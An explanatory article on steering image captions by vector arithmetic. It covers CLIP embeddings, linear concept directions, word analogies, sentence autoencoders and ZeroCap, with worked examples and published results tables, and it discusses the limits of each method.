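# Steering generated captions by adding and subtracting concept vectors: what it can and cannot control

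## What it means to edit a caption by vector arithmetic

Many image captioning systems describe a picture in two stages. One network, the encoder, turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another, the decoder, turns the embedding into text. The embedding is a vector, a point in a space with one axis per number, so anyone with access to it can do arithmetic on it before the decoder runs. Adding a vector for "night" to the embedding of a street photograph should produce a caption that describes a street at night. Subtracting a vector for "dog" from the embedding of a dog on a beach should produce a caption that describes a beach. Neither edit requires retraining the system or changing the picture.

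Whether this works depends on how the vectors got their meaning, and on what the decoder does with a vector that no picture produced.

### From picture to vector to sentence

Much of this work uses CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text, on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Both encoders produce vectors in the same space. Each training step compared every image in a batch with every text, then adjusted the encoders to make true pairs more similar and mismatched pairs less similar. A batch held 32,768 pairs, which gave 32,768 correct matches and more than a billion wrong ones. After enough training, a photograph of a dog on a beach matches "a dog on a beach" better than it matches other captions.

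The measure of a match is cosine similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, define it as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, or equivalently the dot product of the two after scaling each to length 1:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1 before comparing, which causes considerable problems, discussed below.

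Steck and his co-authors also show that for some simple models the cosines come out arbitrary. CLIP is on safer ground, though only for one kind of comparison: between an image and a text, the cosine is the very quantity that training optimised. A cosine between two texts, or between an edited vector and anything else, has no such backing. (Image and text embeddings also sit in separate regions of the space, a separation that researchers call the modality gap.)

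CLIP can compare images with captions, but it can't write captions. Its developers first tried to train a model to predict the words of each caption but gave up because it learned too slowly, so CLIP has no decoder. Captioning with CLIP therefore requires a separate decoder, usually a language model. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how such a model produces text. The model looks up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) written so far, passes these vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from the other tokens, and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

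*ZeroCap* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of using a CLIP vector to caption a picture. ClipCap converts the vector into an extra input token for GPT-2, a small language model, and retrains GPT-2 to continue from it. ZeroCap leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged and, at every word, nudges the model towards continuations whose CLIP text embedding matches the image embedding. Neither design checks that the vector came from a photograph, so an edited vector can be used in its place. Editing can go wrong for the same reason, because the edited vector may be one that no photograph would produce.

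### A concept as a direction

A CLIP embedding has several hundred numbers, none of which is labeled "dog". Caption arithmetic assumes that concepts correspond to directions, so moving the vector along the "dog" direction adds more of that concept and moving it the opposite way removes some. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes this idea as attractive because, if it holds, linear algebra is enough to interpret and steer concepts inside a model.

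*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) defines a concept direction using pairs of inputs that differ only in the value of one concept, such as the same street by day and by night. If "night" is a direction, the difference between the day and night embeddings should be about the same for a street, a harbour and a kitchen.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves that a set of phrase embeddings splits exactly into a sum, with one part for each ingredient of the phrase, if and only if the difference between any two of them does not depend on the ingredients the two phrases share. In the paper's example, three colours and two objects combine to give six phrases. If the condition holds, the embedding of "a red bike" is the sum of a vector common to all six phrases, a red part and a bike part. The red part is the average embedding of the red phrases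 minus the common vector.

So the red part differs from the embedding of the word "red". The embedding of a bare word also contains whatever all text embeddings have in common, and subtracting it removes that too. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, deal with this by first subtracting the mean embedding of a large and varied list of words. Trager and colleagues point out that the embedding of an empty text is not the zero vector, so it does not provide a natural zero either.

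In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review the evidence that networks represent concepts as directions. The strong form of this claim, that all concepts are directions, has counterexamples (some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle). The weak form, that some concepts are directions, is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. They propose making the claim separately for each model, layer, concept and data set.

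Researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello and then used a linear classifier to try to read the state of the board from the network's hidden states. The classifier was right 62 to 75 percent of the time when it labeled pieces as black or white, but 99 percent of the time when it labeled them as "mine" or "yours". The hidden states had a direction for "mine" versus "yours", which is not the distinction a person would have tried first.

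Lee and colleagues also distinguish between being able to read a concept from a vector and the network using that part of the vector to produce its output. Caption editing depends on the network using it. If the decoder gets its information about a dog from elsewhere, removing a direction that detects dogs perfectly might leave the caption unchanged.

### Four operations

Here x is the embedding of the image, d is a concept vector of length 1, and s is the steering strength, the number that multiplies d.

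| Operation | Formula | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a concept | x + s·d | "a street" becomes "a street at night" |
| Subtracting a concept | x − s·d | "a dog on a beach" becomes "a beach" |
| Adding a difference | A − B + C | a dog photograph, minus "dog", plus "cat", gives a cat |
| Projection removal | x − (x · d)·d | nothing along the dog direction remains |

If B and C are both word embeddings, taking their difference cancels whatever all word embeddings share, so only the contrast between "dog" and "cat" is added to the image vector. Plain subtraction lacks this advantage, but it doesn't require the editor to name a replacement.

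Subtracting more of the "dog" concept than a vector contains leaves it with a negative amount of dog. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, argue that most negative concepts have no meaning, because a concept like "tiger" has no opposite the way "day" has "night". They found that even antonyms are not negatives of each other in CLIP's space. The decoder will still produce a sentence from a vector with a negative concept.

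With plain addition and subtraction, someone has to choose s, whereas projection removal sets it automatically. Braun explains that any vector splits into a part along the concept direction, whose size measures how strongly the concept is present, and a part at right angles to it. Projection removal keeps only the part at right angles. With real concepts, this often isn't the edit one wants.

### A worked example in two dimensions

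Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with dog = (1, 0) and beach = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6, so the two concepts overlap. Let the image's embedding be their sum, dog + beach = (1.6, 0.8).

Subtracting dog at strength 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the beach vector. This works because the edit removes one whole dog vector, which is how much the image contains.

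Projection removal does worse because it removes part of the beach along with the dog. The image has 1.6 units along the dog direction, of which 1 came from the dog and 0.6 from the beach. Removing all 1.6 leaves (0, 0.8), whose cosine with beach is only 0.8.

CLIP scales image vectors to length 1. Doing that before the edit turns the image vector into (0.89, 0.45), which has a cosine of 0.89 with both dog and beach. Subtracting a full dog vector then gives about (−0.11, 0.45). The cosine with dog is now negative, and the cosine with beach, which the edit was supposed to keep, has fallen from 0.89 to 0.64. The same subtraction worked perfectly without scaling. Scaling shrank the dog part of the image vector to 0.56 of its original length, so 0.56 was the right amount to subtract.

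| Strength of dog subtracted from the scaled image | Cosine with beach | Cosine with dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.56 (exact) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.89 (same as projection removal) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 | −0.23 |

The last column shows that the cosine with "dog" is still 0.60 at the exact answer, because the vector for a pure beach is itself that similar to the vector for "dog". Turning up the strength until the result no longer resembles "dog" at all will therefore overshoot.

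The errors here have two separate causes. First, the dog and beach vectors overlap. If they were orthogonal, projection removal would be exact at any scaling. Second, we don't know the coefficient of dog in the image vector. Even if the concepts were orthogonal, subtracting the full dog vector from the scaled image vector would leave a result whose cosine with beach is only 0.92.

Concept vectors often overlap in practice. Tokas and colleagues give "baldness" and "male" as concepts that can end up with similar vectors. They adjust a set of concept vectors together until all are at right angles to one another, moving each as little as possible. In the toy example, this changes dog to (0.95, −0.32), and projection removal with the new vector leaves a cosine of 0.95 with beach instead of 0.8. But the adjustment covers only the concepts included in the set, and Tokas and colleagues warn that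 it may add noise with some models.

With both vectors known, one could also just solve for the two coefficients. An editor of real captions knows the vector for "dog" and does not have a list of everything else in the photograph. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each vector as a sum of a few of them, are one attempt to supply that list.)

Bhalla and colleagues measured the coefficients in CLIP. They put one picture in the top left corner of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right, embedded the two pictures and the canvas, and solved for the coefficients that best rebuilt the canvas's embedding from those of the two pictures. Over three image data sets, the average coefficients were between 0.42 and 0.48, with a spread of 0.08 or 0.09. For pairs of captions joined end to end, they were 0.59 and 0.47, with a spread of 0.12. They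 take this as preliminary evidence that CLIP is linear, since the embedding of two things together is roughly the average of their embeddings.

By these numbers, subtracting a full concept vector removes about twice what is there, and because the amount varies between images, no single strength suits them all. The rebuilt vector also had a cosine of only about 0.76 with the true one for images (0.88 for text), so about 58 percent (0.76 squared) of the canvas embedding's squared length lies along the weighted sum. The rest belongs to neither picture alone. These two pictures were set apart on a blank background, and a dog half buried in sand is unlikely to separate more cleanly.

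### Three tests of an edit

An edit should be judged by the caption it produces, since cosines describe only the vector. The edit succeeds if the intended concept changes, the rest of the caption stays the same, and the text is still fluent.

Suppose an edit is meant to remove "dog" from the caption "a dog running on a beach". "An empty beach" passes all three tests. "A cat running on a beach" removes the dog but adds an animal that is not in the picture, which is an off-target change (any change other than the one the edit was meant to make). A program that only searches for the word "dog" would wrongly count "a puppy on a beach" as a success. A strength high enough to reduce the caption to gibberish will always remove the dog, so a success rate for removal means little without the other two scores.

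Research on steering language models already has a way to combine such scores. A steering vector is a concept direction added to a model's hidden states while it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses another language model to grade steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appears, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. It combines the grades with the harmonic mean, which a single low grade pulls down sharply. Grades of 2, 2 and 0 average 1.33, but their harmonic mean is 0. Captions need a stricter test of relevance, because a caption can stay on the subject of the photograph and still get its contents wrong.

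An edit that does better on one of the three tests tends to do worse on the others. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling two language models and found that the intended effect and the side effects generally grew together as the strength rose. The method closest to caption arithmetic adds the difference between the average hidden state with a concept and the average without it. On the smaller model, it raised the concept grade by 0.31 points but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Asking for the concept in the prompt raised the grade by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. The models were answering instructions, not writing captions, so the figures won't carry over, but they give a fair idea of how much an edit can damage the text while its target score rises.

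This is also why one good example proves little. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering vectors on 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour. The vectors worked on average, but they pushed the answer the wrong way for about a third of the questions, from 3 percent in the best set to 50 percent in the worst. With a failure rate of one third, three examples drawn at random will all succeed about 30 percent of the time, and an author who picks the examples can ensure that all three do.

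The choice of strength can likewise make a method look better than it is. In the toy example, a strength of 0.56 gave a perfect beach, but choosing it required already knowing the answer. A researcher who tries ten strengths on each photograph and reports the best caption is also using the answer to choose the strength. Wu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the strength on one half of the instructions and scoring on the other half. Yang and colleagues add a control in which they shuffle the examples with and without the concept before computing the direction, so the resulting vector doesn't represent any particular concept. The same check would suit captions. If subtracting a meaningless vector of the same length also removes the dog from a caption, we can't learn anything about the direction for "dog" from the dog's removal.

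## From word analogies to decoded sentences, 2013 to 2023

Caption arithmetic descends from a result about single words. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took word vectors from a language model trained on 320 million words of broadcast news and found that king − man + woman gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". They tested this kind of arithmetic on questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", computing saw − see + return and searching a vocabulary of 82,000 words for the one whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. With their best vectors, they answered 39.6 percent of 8,000 grammatical questions correctly, compared with a small fraction of one percent for guessing.

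Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, wrote a larger test of 19,544 questions, some grammatical and some about meaning, such as capitals and currencies. They also introduced skip-gram, a cheaper method that learns a word's vector by predicting the words around it. Skip-gram vectors answered 59 percent of the grammatical questions and 55 percent of the others. (ZeroCap would pose similar questions with pictures in 2021.)

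Looking up a word is much easier than writing a caption. The search can only return a real word, so the answer is always fluent, and a one-word answer has no other content that the edit could damage. That leaves only one of the three tests of an edit, which is whether the intended concept changed.

### The excluded words

Even on that test, the scores overstate how well the method works, because the search skips the three words in the question. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) allowed those words as answers. For a question like "man is to king as woman is to what?", the nearest word was then the starting word ("king") in 93 percent of cases and the word whose vector had just been added ("woman") in another 5 percent. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) found that accuracy on the larger 2013 test fell from 74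 to 21 percent when the search could return any word. The exclusion also produced some notorious examples of bias. For instance, "he is to doctor as she is to what?" gives "nurse" when the question's words are excluded, but "doctor" when they are allowed.

An example with invented numbers shows why the starting word usually wins. If all vectors have length 1, a candidate's score is its similarity to "king", minus its similarity to "man", plus its similarity to "woman". Suppose "queen" has similarities of 0.65, 0.20 and 0.35 to these words, for a score of 0.80. "King" has a similarity of 1 to itself. If its similarity is 0.30 to "man" and 0.20 to "woman", it scores 0.90 and wins. The edit moved the vector towards "queen", but the vector is still closer to "king".

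Once the search excludes "king", the nearest remaining word may be correct even if the edit contributed nothing. Linzen tested this by ignoring the other two words and returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word. This got 70 percent of the plurals right, since "bananas" is already close to "banana". Subtracting the singular-to-plural difference instead of adding it still got 45 percent right. Over all categories, though, the full method scored 60 percent with one set of vectors, while the nearest neighbour scored 24 percent, so the difference vectors carry some information.

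A caption decoder has no list of forbidden answers, so it can repeat the original caption if an edit is too weak. The lower scores are therefore the better guide to what caption arithmetic can do.

The same weakness appears with whole sentences. Zhu and de Melo (2020), in *Sentence Analogies*, built questions from pairs such as "I'm not sure if they can travel to Havana" and the same sentence with "Cuba" in place of "Havana". They also scored answers by lookup, but among sentences instead of words. Averaging each sentence's word vectors gave 82 percent accuracy when the lookup excluded the question's own sentences and 41 percent when it allowed them. For BERT, a language model often used to embed sentences, accuracy fell from 65 to 15 percent.

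Negation was harder still. Zhu and de Melo used pairs such as "There is no man frying a tortilla" and "A man is frying a tortilla", and offered the right answer alongside distractors, one of which was the same sentence with "not" inserted or removed. Several encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored below 1 percent, far worse than guessing. Their vectors evidently change with negation, but no single difference vector adds or removes it.

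### Decoding an edited sentence

Turning an edited vector into a new sentence requires a decoder. A text autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a sentence into a vector and a decoder that learns to rebuild the sentence from that vector. This training does not give meaning to vectors that lie between those of real sentences. In *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2018, first released in 2017), Zhao, Kim and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a generator, a network that turns random noise into sentence vectors. They trained the encoder so that another network could not tell the encoder's vectors from the generator's. Their text model learned from short sentences that read much like photo captions.

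They then edited sentences as follows:

1. They generated a million sentences from the model and parsed each one to find its main verb, subject and modifier.
2. For a sentence whose main verb was, say, "sleeping", they subtracted the mean vector of all the other "sleeping" sentences.
3. They added the mean vector of all sentences whose main verb was "walking".
4. They passed the result through the generator and decoded it 100 times, drawing words at random according to the decoder's probabilities.
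5. They counted a match if at least one of the 100 sentences showed the wanted change. For the matches, they also measured what share of the words came from the original sentence.

They changed subjects and modifiers in the same way.

| Wanted word | Edits with a match (%) | Words shared with the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| walking | 85 | 79.5 |
| standing | 89 | 79.3 |
| man | 92 | 80.2 |
| dog | 88 | 77.0 |
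| two | 86 | 74.1 |
| several | 70 | 67.0 |

The match rates require only one success in 100 tries, which is a very lenient standard. If each try succeeded independently with the same probability, a success rate of 1.9 percent per try would be enough to produce the 85 percent for "walking", and 2.5 percent would produce the 92 percent for "man". The true rates may be much higher, but we can't determine them from the table. The table also has no baseline. "Man" is a common word in such sentences, so 100 samples from an unedited vector might well contain it too.

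The last column is more encouraging. Changing only one word in a ten-word sentence would score 90 percent, so 80 percent means about one extra word changed. But a sentence can keep most of its words and still change meaning in unintended ways. In one of the published successes, the edit from "boy" to "man" also replaced the boy's skateboard with a horse. In another, "The people shine or looks into an area" became "The dog arrives or looks into an area". The subject changed as intended, but neither sentence is fluent. The model had written the original sentences, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a sentence written by a person.

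*Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) compares several autoencoders on review sentences, including the one by Zhao and colleagues. Given "i enjoy hanging out in their hookah lounge" and a vector meant to change the tense, Zhao's model kept the tense and changed "hookah lounge" to "25th lounge". An autoencoder trained to restore sentences from damaged copies correctly changed only "enjoy" to "enjoyed".

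The same paper reports results at three steering strengths for the sentence "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy", edited by adding a vector for positive sentiment. One autoencoder returned the sentence unchanged at strengths 1 and 1.5, then produced "the food is entirely and beef" at 2. The one trained on damaged sentences produced "tremendous and fresh" at 1, "sensational and fresh" at 1.5 and "the food is gigantic" at 2. The first model therefore failed at all three strengths, and even the better one's output no longer described the food's quality at the highest.

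Later work has not always addressed how to choose the strength. *Unified Generation, Reconstruction, and Representation* (2024) computes a sentiment vector as the difference between the means of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences. It tries strengths from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and reports the best one, which probably overstates how well the method works.

### Three out of five

Brunner, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Natural Language Multitasking*, tried organising the space differently. They trained autoencoders on sentences from the European Parliament and gave some of the autoencoders extra decoders, which had to translate the sentence or label each word's part of speech. The extra tasks were meant to make the vector keep different features of the sentence separate.

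They motivated the arithmetic with "Cats are good pets" minus "Dogs are good pets". The shared part should cancel, leaving a vector that turns dogs into cats in any other sentence. The five examples they actually tested were different. These are the results for the model that rebuilt the sentence, translated it into German and labeled its words:

| Difference added | Sentence edited | Result |
|---|---|---|
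| "I am one." − "I am two." | "You are two." | "You are one." |
| "This example works." − "This example fails." | "Another attempt fails." | "Another attempts work." |
| "A word in a phrase." − the same with "tree" for "word" | "A tree is green." | "A word is green." |
| "The end is easier." − the same with "start" for "end" | "A start is next!" | "A need aid not!" |
| "A large number of people want to work." − the same with "small" for "large" | "A small sentence is enough." | "A large sector for challenge." |

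Brunner and colleagues count the first three as successes, although the second has a grammatical slip. In the fifth, "small" became "large", but most of the rest of the sentence changed too. They say that they did not pick the examples for their results and that five examples are not representative. Three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

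A model without the word-labeling decoder failed on all five, with outputs such as "You ready no." It also made 22 errors in a clustering test of 14 sentence patterns, which the labeling model separated perfectly. But its vectors were longer too, 1,024 numbers against 256, so the comparison doesn't show whether the labels made the difference.

### Learning the operation instead

All these methods rely on addition and subtraction working in the vector space. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Spaces*, trained the operations along with the space. Their system, InterSent, encodes each sentence as one vector. A small two-layer network takes two of these vectors and computes a third, which a decoder turns into text.

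One such network performs fusion, which combines two sentences into one. Another performs difference, which takes a sentence that contains all the content of a second sentence and removes that content. Training used pairs of input sentences, each with a known target sentence. It pushed the network's output towards the target's vector while also training the decoder to write the target from that output.

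Huang and colleagues also trained a version that used addition and subtraction instead of the two networks. They scored both versions with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the output shares with the target in the same order, on a scale up to 100. The fusion network scored 82.19, compared with 59.02 for addition. The difference network scored 64.34, compared with 62.28 for subtraction.

One likely reason for the gap in fusion is that addition ignores order. A + B equals B + A, but "Wanting to do more than just straight news, they hired comedians" puts the two statements in a definite order and relation. A network that receives the vectors in separate slots can use their order. Subtraction already depends on order, so a network has less room to improve on it. A network can still adjust how much to remove for each pair, whereas plain subtraction always removes one full vector.

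Both scores for difference are modest, so the near-tie doesn't mean that subtraction works well. In one example, InterSent fused "They wanted to do more than just straight news" with "They hired comedians who were talented vocalists". Subtracting the first sentence from the result should have given back the second. Even with the learned network, the output was "They wanted to hire talented comedians who were more vocal", which is fluent and on topic but says something else.

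Subtraction works less well when it cancels something the editor meant to keep. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) reports that adding two sentence vectors with a shared topic, such as animals, tends to give another sentence on that topic. Subtracting one from the other loses the topic, which in one case changed from water to quartz. The algebra makes this expected, because the difference between two sentences about water contains little about water, and the decoder must still produce a sentence on some topic.

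InterSent's drawback for caption editing is that it needs many examples of each operation, paired with the right answers. Plenty of fusion and difference data exists, but someone who wants to add "night" or remove "dog" would need a suitable collection of edited captions or have to express the edit as a whole sentence. Plain arithmetic needs only a vector for the concept.

### What lies halfway between two sentences

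A stronger decoder makes the results look much cleaner. SONAR is a sentence autoencoder built from a large translation model. *SPARTA* (2025) describes SONAR's training, which combines translating sentences, restoring damaged ones and placing translations of the same sentence close together. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) mixed two SONAR vectors in different proportions and decoded the results to test whether the points between them produce sensible sentences.

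| Share of the second sentence | Decoded sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | I like to run in the park. |
| 0.25 | I like to run in the park. |
| 0.5 | I like to walk in the park. |
| 0.75 | I like to walk in the library. |
| 1 | I like to walk in the library. |

The vector moved by the same amount at every step, but the sentence changed only twice. The midpoint takes "walk" from one sentence and "park" from the other, rather than blending the two as grey blends black and white.

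The same thing happened with a second pair of sentences, two opposite reviews. One described terrible food and slow service, the other excellent food and prompt service. From the midpoint between their embeddings, SONAR's decoder produced a sentence describing excellent food and slow service. It did not call the restaurant mediocre, as an average of the two reviews would.

This probably happens because the vector changes continuously but the decoder has to output one word or another. Suppose the probability of "library" rather than "park" rises smoothly from 1 percent at one end of the line to 99 percent at the other. A decoder that prints the likelier word will print "park" until the probability passes 50 percent, and "library" after that. SONAR's default search keeps the five best partial sentences at each step, but it too outputs only the best one at the end. Each word has its own switching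 point, and at the halfway mark "run" had changed to "walk" but "park" had not yet changed to "library".

Training adds to the effect because SONAR's decoder learned to produce real sentences, sometimes from damaged input. A vector that matches no sentence exactly therefore still tends to yield a well-formed one. Brunner and colleagues' decoders wrote letter by letter, with much less to keep their output well-formed. One produced "Whin to shakin the weaknes fan?" from a vector between those of two ordinary sentences.

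The decoder may also have produced "walk in the park" because it is a stock phrase, which a decoder trained on a great deal of text will favour over rarer combinations. The example can't separate this effect from that of the switching points. If the test were repeated with "walk in the park" and "run in the library" as the two ends, and the midpoint were "walk in the park" again, the phrase's familiarity from training would be the better explanation.

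Snapping to whole phrases has limits. In *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, a path between two sentences with different structures passed through a sentence unrelated to either. The paper attributes this to a gap between clusters of sentences. Kersting and colleagues took a point near the middle of the line between two long sentences about planning a journey, moved it off the line in a random direction, and decoded it. The result began with "meticulous preparation for the pernicious intercontinental journey" and then got worse.

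Because of switching points, a small increase in steering strength may do nothing and the next may replace a word. Another word may also switch before the intended one. If "beach" has a lower switching point than "dog", subtracting "dog" will change "beach" before it removes "dog". Switching points also make Zhao and colleagues' results hard to compare with SONAR's. A word with a 2 percent probability can appear in 100 random samples, but a search for the most likely sentence will normally leave it out.

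The size of a change in the vector is also a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Kersting and colleagues took a long sentence stating that funding "may be available". When they changed this to "may very well be available", the new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. When they changed it to "may not be available", the similarity was 0.98, so reversing the meaning moved the vector less than adding emphasis did.

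Kersting and colleagues also added small random vectors to the embedding of a sentence that put the cost of a regulation at $7.7 million to $87 million, with a central estimate of $29 million. The ten decoded versions were mostly fluent and all kept the central estimate, but they all got the range wrong. One gave it as $7,700 to $8,700. Some of the errors may come from SONAR itself rather than the added noise, since the researchers don't show the sentence decoded without it.

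## ZeroCap, 2021: writing sentences from sums and differences of CLIP vectors

The sentence autoencoders learned to decode the same vectors that researchers then edited, but CLIP has no decoder. ZeroCap, by Tewel and colleagues, turns CLIP vectors into sentences without any training by using CLIP to steer GPT-2's choice of each token towards a target vector. For an ordinary caption, the target is the embedding of a photograph. For caption arithmetic, the target is a sum or difference of embeddings, and the only other change is a setting that makes the text end sooner.

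### How ZeroCap chooses a word

ZeroCap steers GPT-2 through attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on the ones before it. At every layer, each earlier token has a key vector and a value vector, and the newest token also has a query vector. GPT-2 compares the query with all the keys and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match the query best. It stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token, and ZeroCap changes these stored vectors to influence which token comes next.

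The text starts from a prompt, usually "Image of a". For each new token, ZeroCap does the following:

1. GPT-2 gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and ZeroCap takes the 512 likeliest as candidates.
2. ZeroCap appends each candidate to the text so far and embeds the 512 resulting texts with CLIP.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between each text and the target vector, divides it by 0.01, and turns the results into probabilities.
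4. It computes a loss with two parts. One measures how far GPT-2's probabilities are from CLIP's. The other, which has a weight of 0.2, measures how far they have moved from what GPT-2 gave originally.
5. It takes five gradient steps, each of which shifts the stored keys and values a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. GPT-2 predicts the token again, now from the adjusted keys and values.

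In symbols, with t_k for the CLIP embedding of the text that ends in candidate k:

p_k ∝ exp(cos(t_k, target) / 0.01)

loss = CE(CLIP's probabilities, GPT-2's) + 0.2 · CE(GPT-2's now, GPT-2's originally)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences in similarity. If one text's cosine is 0.01 higher than another's, its probability is 2.7 times as high, and a difference of 0.05 makes it about 150 times as high.

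The second part of the loss keeps the text readable. When Tewel and colleagues raised its weight above 0.2, the captions became more fluent but matched the pictures less well, which is the usual trade-off in steering.

ZeroCap also keeps five partial captions going at once and outputs the one that CLIP rates best. This helps with words that GPT-2 splits into pieces, such as "zebra", which becomes "zeb" and "ra". Without the parallel captions, ZeroCap described zebras as striped animals because it never selected "zeb" on its own. Two smaller rules halve the probability of any token used in the last four steps and gradually raise the probability that the caption ends.

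### What a sum or difference rewards

The target vector enters only through a cosine, so we can work out exactly what the arithmetic does. Let A and B be the embeddings of two pictures and t the embedding of a candidate text, all of length 1. Then

cos(t, A + B) = (t·A + t·B) / |A + B|

cos(t, A − B) = (t·A − t·B) / |A − B|

Text scores highly against the sum of two pictures' vectors if it matches both pictures, and against the difference A − B if it matches picture A better than picture B. A text that describes both pictures equally well therefore scores zero against the difference, however accurate it is. The word analogies used the same scoring rule.

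When the target is the difference A − B, a text's score depends only on how far its cosine with A exceeds its cosine with B. A text with cosines of 0.30 with A and 0.25 with B describes A much better than one with 0.15 and 0.05, but the second scores higher because its margin is 0.10 rather than 0.05. The part of the loss that protects fluency can't correct this, because it doesn't depend on the pictures.

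Dividing by |A − B| also amplifies small differences. If two pictures have a cosine of 0.9, |A − B| is about 0.45, so dividing by it more than doubles every margin. Subtracting one picture from a similar one therefore produces a full-strength description of whatever small difference remains, whether that is the colour of an apple or the lighting behind it.

### The published examples

| Operation | Inputs | Text |
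|---|---|---|
| Addition | man running + police hat | "A police officer…" |
| Addition | man + hammer | "The judge" |
| Addition | phone + apple | "Apple's iPhone released" |
| Addition | tree + Canadian flag | "Toronto Maple" |
| Subtraction | caricature of an airplane − photograph of one | "A caricature illustration" |
| Subtraction | a red and a green apple, one minus the other | the colour, such as "Red" |
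| Subtraction | many basketballs − one basketball | "a bunch" |
| Subtraction | skateboard tournament − skateboard | "The event" |
| Subtraction | skateboard − skateboard tournament | "schematic fossil view" |
| Both | Obama − American flag + German flag | "Angela Merkel" |
| Both | Italy − pizza + baguette | "France" |
| Image and text | breakfast + "image of a night" − "image of a day" | "Nighttime dinner" |

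Adding the police hat came closest to editing a caption, since the runner remained but became a police officer. The other sums produced looser associations. A man with a hammer became a judge, presumably because judges use gavels, and the text no longer mentioned the hammer. Adding the Canadian flag introduced Toronto, which neither picture shows. The name of the hockey team "Toronto Maple Leafs" probably appeared many times in GPT-2's training data.

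The subtraction examples are a different operation from the one that removes a dog from a beach. One apple minus the other gives "Red", which names the difference but loses the apple, just as subtracting one sentence from another loses their shared topic. Keeping the apple would require subtracting a vector for the colour alone, at a smaller weight. The paper gives every picture a weight of 1 and doesn't vary it. The program by Tewel, Shalev and colleagues (2021), *Pytorch Implementation of Zero-Shot Image-to-Text Generation for Visual-Semantic Arithmetic*, accepts other weights, but its example uses 1 for a woman, 1 for a king and −1 for a man.

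Tewel and colleagues note that subtraction doesn't work equally well in both directions, and the two skateboard results show how badly it can fail. The two target vectors are exact negatives of each other, so if "The event" is the text most similar to one, it is the text least similar to the other. The target of the reversed subtraction is therefore whatever is least like an event. English has no phrase for that, and the decoder produced a phrase about fossils instead. Bhalla and colleagues made the same argument about "tiger", which has no opposite. Reversing the subtraction works for the apples because each apple has its own colour to name.

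The caption "Nighttime dinner" comes from combining an image with the contrast between two phrases. It completes an analogy well (breakfast is to day as dinner is to night), but it works less well as an edited caption. The picture still shows breakfast, and an editor who wanted to change only the time of day has also changed the meal.

### The visual relations benchmark

To test more than single examples, Tewel and colleagues built a benchmark of 320 relations of five kinds, such as food to country and country to capital. Each question applies the direction from one pair of pictures to a picture from another pair. For instance, Japan minus sushi should give a direction from food to country, and adding that direction to a picture of pizza should make ZeroCap write "Italy".

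ZeroCap used three scores. Recall is the share of questions for which the right word appears among the first five words of the output. BLEU-1 is the share of the output's words that are right, so extra words lower it. A CLIP score compares the output's embedding with that of the right answer.

They ran the same questions through ClipCap, the captioning system that feeds the CLIP vector to GPT-2 as input.

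| Relation | ZeroCap recall | ZeroCap BLEU-1 | ClipCap recall | ClipCap BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building to country | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| CEO to company | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Food to country | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader to country | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.008 |

A recall of about 0.3 is impressive for a system not trained for the task. ZeroCap can write almost any words, and unlike the usual word analogy test, the benchmark doesn't stop it from repeating its inputs. The scoring is also strict, so "US" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "USA".

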